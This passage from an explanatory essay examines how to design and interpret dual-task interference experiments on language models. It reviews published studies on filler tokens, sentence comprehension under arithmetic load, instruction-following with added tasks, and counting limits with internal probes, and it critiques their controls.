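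They also found that filler placed before the question did not improve performance. The model can't work on the question while processing that filler because it hasn't seen the question yet. An experimenter can use this as a control by putting the same unrelated text before the question in one condition and after it in another.

Filler can also change a score for reasons unrelated to hidden computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 points, depending on the model, task and type of filler. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of four-digit multiplications without filler, but almost none after lists of animals, fruits or colours, where it produced long outputs instead of short answers. In another test, filler still helped when the filler tokens couldn't attend to anything before them, including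 the question, so that gain can't have come from computation on the problem at those tokens.

A model can do only limited reasoning while it outputs dots. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows this for an idealised kind of transformer that must decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The number of written steps it needs grows in proportion to the string's length, while the number of dots it needs grows faster than any polynomial. If this carries over to real models, unrelated text should reduce performance most on questions with many dependent steps. A question that combines two facts may need no written steps.

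Unrelated text can even improve accuracy by preventing reasoning that would have lowered it. People do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. Describing a face, for example, can make it harder to recognise later. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) found that written reasoning also lowers models' accuracy on some of these tasks. Models showed a similar loss on the overlapping shapes in the geometry tests. In contrast, Ku and colleagues describe models that chose between gambles almost perfectly rationally with written reasoning, but noisily without it.

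An experimenter should therefore measure how much reasoning helps on each type of question before replacing the reasoning with other text. If reasoning adds 20 points on questions that need two sources and nothing on questions that need one, any replacement text will seem to disrupt the model's ability to combine sources.

### The full design

Suppose a researcher shows a model a picture of seven crates, tells it in text that each crate holds 12 jars, and asks how many jars there are. The model needs both the picture and the text to answer. In the one-source versions, both numbers are in the picture (with "12" printed on the crates) or both are in the text. All versions require the same multiplication, so the arithmetic can't explain any difference in results between them.

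The experimenter then adds one of three kinds of second task:

- A verbal task, such as reading a short story and reporting who spoke last.
- A non-verbal task, such as following a dot through a series of pictures and reporting where it stops.
- A control with the same amount of material as one of the other tasks, but with the answer printed in the prompt.

As in tests on people, the verbal and non-verbal tasks should be equally hard when done alone. Each needs its own control, because pictures and stories add different kinds of tokens. The non-verbal task is harder to design because a model that is allowed to write before it answers can turn the dot's path into a written list of positions. At least one version should therefore require an immediate answer.

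Suppose the results are these (the figures are invented):

| Second task | One source | Two sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| Controls | 95% | 90% |
| Non-verbal | 90% | 85% |
| Verbal | 90% | 60% |

The verbal task costs 30 points on two-source questions and 5 on one-source questions. The difference is the extra loss on questions that require combining:

$$(90 - 60) - (95 - 90) = 25 \text{ points}.$$

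The non-verbal task lowers the score on each by 5 points, so its extra loss is zero. In this example, a 25-point loss is specific to combining under a verbal load.

The verbal task may have lowered accuracy more on two-source questions because they were harder to begin with. It doubled the errors on one-source questions, from 5% to 10%. If it had also doubled the errors on two-source questions, accuracy on them would have fallen to 80%, not to the observed 60%. Comparing the two tasks directly avoids the problem. Both lower one-source accuracy to 90%, but two-source accuracy is 60% with the verbal task and 85% with the other. With 200 questions in each condition, the margin of error on this 25-point gap is about 10 points either way.

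The experimenter should run the whole design twice, once with written reasoning and once with immediate answers. If the extra loss appears only with written reasoning, the verbal task probably disrupts the steps the model writes. If it also appears with immediate answers, the disruption happens in the model's internal computation.

The experimenter also has to check that the model did the second task. A model that ignores the story can keep its full score on the crates, and the results will look as if there were no interference. The experimenter should therefore report accuracy on both tasks, separately for each type of question. If the model follows the story in 95% of one-source trials but only 60% of two-source trials, there is interference even if the crate scores don't change.

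A common remedy is to discard trials with a wrong second answer, but this can bias the results because the remaining trials may be easier. Experimenters should therefore report how many trials they discarded in each condition.

### Other reasons for a lower score

In published experiments, a second task often comes with other changes, such as a longer prompt, confusing material, competing instructions or an unusual format. Emura and Sugawara took more care than most to separate the effects of these changes. They gave seven models sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked whether the bartender had blended the cocktail. Going by the grammar, the answer is no, but a reader who relies on what usually happens would say yes.

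Emura and Sugawara tested models in three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the sentence. In the second, the sentence's words alternated with the pieces of a sum ("The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the ="), and the model had to ignore the sum. In the third, the text was mixed in the same way, but the model had to solve the sums as well. They removed trials in which the model got a sum wrong, so the remaining trials were ones where it had done the second task.

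For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, the jumbled text alone made implausible sentences harder, and solving the sums generally made no clear further difference. Without the condition that used jumbled text alone, an experimenter would have attributed the difficulty to the arithmetic. Solving the sums did have an additional effect on GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, although the last two stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout.

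Emura and Sugawara conclude that solving the sums used up resources the models needed for grammar. But the prompt for the third condition also told the models to prioritize the quality of the arithmetic over the question about the sentence. Part of the drop could therefore come from models following that instruction. A fairer comparison would give both tasks equal priority.

Emura and Sugawara also ran a small version with people. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 points with the sentence alone, 3.5 points with sums to ignore and 6.4 points with sums to solve. The gap grew in the expected direction, but only 14 of the 33 participants met the inclusion criteria, and they didn't test the differences statistically.

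Gupta and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of problem. The table shows average accuracy with each of the second tasks from CogLoadBench.

| Main task | None | Holding words | Counting | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Tracing a chain of changes | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Completing analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

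Four of the five models got worse at mathematics when they had to remember three words, by about 3 points on average. Counting and arithmetic lowered their scores by about 7 points each. The fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved by 14.5 points when remembering words, so the average across all five shows almost no effect. Remembering words seems unlikely to free up capacity for mathematics. The additional instruction or the extra field in the reply probably changed how Llama answered.

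Gupta and colleagues scored only the main answer, so a model that didn't try to count would have looked resistant to interference. The condition without a second task also had a shorter prompt and a simpler reply format. These results are good evidence that adding a task can lower accuracy, but they don't tell us much about why.

Their other experiments show how large the rival effects can be. Increasing the number of problems in the prompt from one to 50, with only one to answer, lowered accuracy on mathematics from 89.3% to 75.3%. With the number of problems held constant, accuracy was 79.7% when the distractors were similar to the target problem and 87.8% when they were not. For a target problem about Julia's scones, for example, the similar distractors were about Julia's cookies and the others were about someone else's sports results. On analogies, similar distractors lowered accuracy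 from 52.3% to 21.0%. Mixing the sentences of different problems lowered accuracy on mathematics from 89.5% to 55.1%, a much larger loss than any second task caused.

In the crate example, a story about boxes of bottles would be a poor second task because the model might confuse it with the first.

Gupta and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise demanding prompts from the model's internal states. If every kind of demand drew on one shared resource, a classifier trained on some kinds might recognise the others. But a classifier trained on the other four kinds did no better than chance at recognising prompts with a second task (it scored 0.458, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This result doesn't support the idea of a general load, although the classifier used averages over many tokens, which could hide a shared signal.

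Conflicting instructions are a particular problem when the second task is to follow a format. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models writing tasks with a formatting instruction, such as using only capital letters, and then added other tasks. The models followed 86.1% to 89.3% of the formatting instructions without added tasks, and 66.7% to 72.2% when the prompt also contained five mathematics problems.

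Mittal compares this to people forgetting something they had intended to do. Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of the reply. When one mathematics problem followed the writing task, DeepSeek-V3.1's success at ending with a given phrase fell by 50 points, while all three models avoided forbidden words at least as reliably as before. The test used only six prompts of each type, and adding the problem may have made the instruction ambiguous. If someone asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase and then adds a mathematics problem, the phrase could belong after the essay or after the solution. A model that put it after the essay would fail the check even if it had remembered the instruction.

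In a second version, Mittal put the formatting instruction first under a prominent heading and ended with a reminder to follow it. The models then complied in at least 90% of cases. However, this version also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do. The reminder may well have helped, but the experiment can't show how much.

In Mittal's tests, when o4-mini had one mathematics problem to solve, adding a formatting instruction lowered its accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9%. The much larger drop Mittal reports, from 93% to 27%, compares one problem without the instruction to three problems with it. Accuracy was also higher with five problems (53.7%) than with three (26.7%), although a growing load should reduce it.

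### A second task while counting

Dai and Fan ran the best-controlled of these experiments, using counting as the main task. They showed a model a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. The model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. Across the measurements with a clear limit, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy stays close to 100% up to the limit and then collapses within a narrow range of lengths, so a shift in the limit is fairly easy to detect.

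How high a model can count depends on the format as well as the model. One frontier model could count to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs did. In 77 models that can run with or without written reasoning, the median limit was the same either way. This makes counting a useful main task, because a model can't easily avoid interference by taking notes.

Dai and Fan placed a second task before the row of letters and asked for its answer before the count. In one task, the models had to follow a chain of pointers, where each entry gives the location of the next. In two others, they had to apply a rule to a row or a grid of digits and report how often a given digit then occurred. The two controls were a grid with its answer printed in the prompt and a passage with a simple reading question. Dai and Fan measured each limit five times in two models.

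| Second task | Gemini 3.7 Flash, average limit | Claude Sonnet 5, average limit | Second task correct (Gemini, Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 357 | 95 | – |
| Grid with printed answer | 324 | 88 | 100%, 100% |
| Reading question | 367 | 85 | 100%, 100% |
| Pointer chain | 332 | 63 | 100%, 100% |
| Rule on a row | 387 | 87 | 89%, 91% |
| Rule on a grid | 291 | 84 | 92%, 65% |

Only the pointer chain clearly lowered the limit. Claude's limit with it was between 62 and 64 in all five measurements, about a third lower than without a second task and well below both controls. Gemini's limit fell by 19% with the grid rule, but it also fell by 9% with the grid and a printed answer, and the difference between the two could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

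Repeating the measurements changed the conclusion. In the first round, which measured each task once, the rule on a row seemed to lower the limit by 36% in Gemini and 28% in Claude. Neither effect persisted over five measurements. Gemini's limit ranged from 290 to 394 even without a second task.

The two tasks in Claude's grid condition seem to have competed differently. Claude counted about as well as it did with the controls, but it got only 65% of the grids right, even though Dai and Fan had set the grids' size at 60% of what it could manage alone. An experimenter who scored only the count would have missed this.

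Dai and Fan say that their evidence fits a shared resource but doesn't distinguish it from other kinds of interference. Claude's limit also dropped to about 63 without the pointer chain, once with the reading question and once in a repeat of plain counting. This counts slightly against a shared resource, because the chain may have triggered a failure that Claude was already prone to instead of using up a fixed share of its capacity.

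A version with three open models failed. When they had to answer immediately, the models got at most 7% of the row and grid rules right, so they weren't really doing those second tasks. In Qwen3.6-35B, the two controls alone cut the counting limit nearly in half, so placing text before the letters was enough to lower the limit, whether or not the text contained a task.

Dai and Fan also looked for the count inside six open models. When a model could still count a row correctly, a linear probe on an early layer gave the exact number 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Beyond a model's counting limit, the early-layer estimate still rose with the true count in all six models, though more slowly. The last-layer estimate fell as the true count rose. Evidently, the early layers still contain some information about the number that doesn't reach the answer.

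They then changed the models' internal states. Shifting the estimate at the final token left the answer almost unchanged, but shifting it at every letter from the middle layers onwards moved the answer in three of the six models. They also replaced the states of the last eight to twelve items with those from a row of a different length. When more items followed, GPT-OSS-20B continued exactly from the other row's count in 10 of 13 cases. The count therefore seems to build up across the letters, at least in some models.

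Dai and Fan didn't use these methods while a model was also doing a second task. Doing so could show where the interference happens. If the early-layer estimate stays accurate while the answer gets worse, the second task disrupts the path from the count to the answer. If the estimate gets worse, the second task disrupts the counting.

None of these experiments uses the full design. Gupta and colleagues, Mittal, Emura and Sugawara, and Dai and Fan all use only text, and none compares questions that need one source with questions that need two. The pointer chain is closer to a verbal task because its current position is easy to put into words, and the grid is the closest to a spatial one. Counting identical letters doesn't require a model to combine anything, so Claude's results don't show that verbal tasks interfere more with combining information. To test combining, an experimenter could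 keep Dai and Fan's controls and repeated measurements but replace the letters with the crate questions and the digit grid with pictures.
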